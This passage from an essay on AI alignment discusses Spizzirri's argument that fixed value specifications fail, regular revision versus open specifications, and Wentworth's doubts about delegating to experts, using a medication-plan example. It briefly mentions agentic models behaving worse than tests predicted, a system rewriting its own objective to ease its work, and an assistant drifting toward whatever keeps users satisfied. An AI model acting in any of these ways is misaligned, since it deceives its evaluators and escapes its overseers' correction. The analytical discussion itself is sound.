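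Spizzirri adds that the known remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices is meant to bridge the is-ought gap, but the data will contain any conflicts among their values. Keeping several objectives is meant to respect plural values, but the objectives may change meaning as the system operates. Collecting data continuously is meant to track these changes, but people may still describe their preferences in the old concepts. He acknowledges that this does not prove that every possible fixed specification would fail.

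He concludes that the trouble comes from closing a specification, meaning that it no longer changes in response to what it governs. He distinguishes four kinds of closure: frozen model parameters, a fixed objective, a lapse in human oversight, and fixed concepts for interpreting values. He counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing.

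Spizzirri cites a 2025 study as evidence that the danger is real. In it, models with tools and some independence behaved worse than ordinary tests predicted. This is a reason to distrust those tests, but the study cannot show whether an open system would have behaved better, because all current models are closed by Spizzirri's own definition.

### Whether an open specification would do better

The simplest response is to revise the specification regularly. Spizzirri objects that this only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, but he also writes that current methods work because developers update them often enough to keep the gap tolerable. Whether that is enough depends on how fast things go wrong and whether anyone can repair the damage. If the woman's doctor reviews her plan every four weeks, a problem that starts at a random time will wait two weeks on average. That may be acceptable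 for a sore knee but not for internal bleeding. Weekly reviews would cut the average wait to three and a half days, which is still far too long for the bleeding. Regular revision can therefore work where errors are visible, slow and reversible. Dangerous and sudden problems need another safeguard, such as an alarm or a limit on what the system may do.

Spizzirri describes three kinds of updating. The first replaces the target at intervals, and the second continuously adjusts the parameters toward a fixed target. He wants the third, "constitutive developmental coupling", in which a system's values consist in its continuing interaction with people and can change in their basic concepts as well as their details. He says such a system has no time "between updates".

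This cannot be literally true of a computer program, which is in some definite state whenever it acts. It is not obviously true of people either, since a nurse on a night shift acts on the values she brought to work. Spizzirri offers two tests: whether a system's objective changes in response to its own operation, and whether its concepts can change without outside retraining. But a system that rewrote its objective to make its work easier could pass both. To exclude such a system, he requires that the changes respond to genuine moral considerations, but he admits that he cannot yet tell such responses from a good imitation. He also says the objection that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution "has force", and he leaves the answer to later papers.

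His prediction is hard to test for a similar reason. He would count the theory as refuted if a closed system stayed aligned as it became more capable and independent and met new situations. But no matter how long such a system behaved well, a defender could say it was not yet capable enough.

An open specification may also drift. An assistant that learns from its users could come to value whatever keeps them satisfied, or whatever the most persistent of them demand. Spizzirri recognises this risk and compares it to raising children, whose moral development adults can watch and correct. But a child has little power while she is learning, whereas an AI system may have more power and run as many copies. Adults also correct children by standards they already hold. Distinguishing drift from improvement in an AI system requires such a standard too, and a fixed standard is the kind of specification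 Spizzirri wants to avoid. He calls this an unresolved design problem.

One compromise is to fix only the procedure for making decisions, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose, and let people change that procedure only slowly. A hospital could let its prescribing rules change every week but require a doctor, a pharmacist and a patient representative to agree to each change. Spizzirri's argument still applies, because the procedure itself might turn out to be bad. But drift becomes easier to notice, because every change has a date, a reason and somebody who approved it.

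### When the person asked cannot judge

All these methods assume that somebody can give a good answer. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, doubts that people who hand over work they don't understand usually can. He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth is writing about AI safety research, but his argument applies to any expert work. Clients may not know what they need, may misunderstand the answers they get, and may be unable to tell a real expert from a confident fraud. If they also can't tell that the result is bad, trying again doesn't help, because they don't know what to fix.

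In the morning tablet example, the value of asking depends on how likely the answer is to be right. If the person who answers is right with probability r, and the system does what she says, asking is worth 50r − 42. That is 8 if she is always right and 3 if she is right 90% of the time. Below 84%, the system would do better to leave the tablets alone. At 70%, asking is worth −7, which is worse than acting on the original guess. The doctor who wrote the instruction surely knows which tablet she meant, but a receptionist who answers the phone may not.

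In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much, since people often successfully delegate work they could not do themselves. He noted that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and that checking work is often easier than doing it. Wentworth replied that delegation mostly succeeds when the client could have done the work, or when the product is standardised and other experts catch the worst mistakes. He gave the example of medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew nothing about rockets could see that astronauts had landed on the moon, whereas Louis XV had no standard way to tell whether a smallpox vaccine worked.

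The disagreement is partly about which tasks are typical, and the woman's plan contains both kinds. She can judge better than anyone whether her knees hurt less, but she can't feel whether her kidneys are slowly getting worse, so she would have no reason to complain until the damage was serious. A blood test lets her doctor detect the decline. A system should also ask people about things they can observe, because "Can you open this bottle?" will usually get a more reliable answer than "Is this regimen suitable for you?"

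Better questions also help only up to a point. Wentworth recalls an aircraft whose pilots kept confusing the identical flap and landing-gear levers until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. That person had to know which mistake to prevent, so Wentworth thinks the best remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject. He expects even partial knowledge to help.

Knowledge does not settle a question when two competent people answer it differently. A question about the morning tablet has one right answer, because one doctor wrote the instruction. But if the system asks whether the woman should keep taking naproxen, her rheumatologist may say yes and her cardiologist no, and the system still has to choose. The clinic can prevent some of these conflicts by deciding in advance whose answer counts on which subject: the author of an instruction on what it means, the pharmacist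 on interactions, and the woman on how much pain she will put up with to avoid a bleed.
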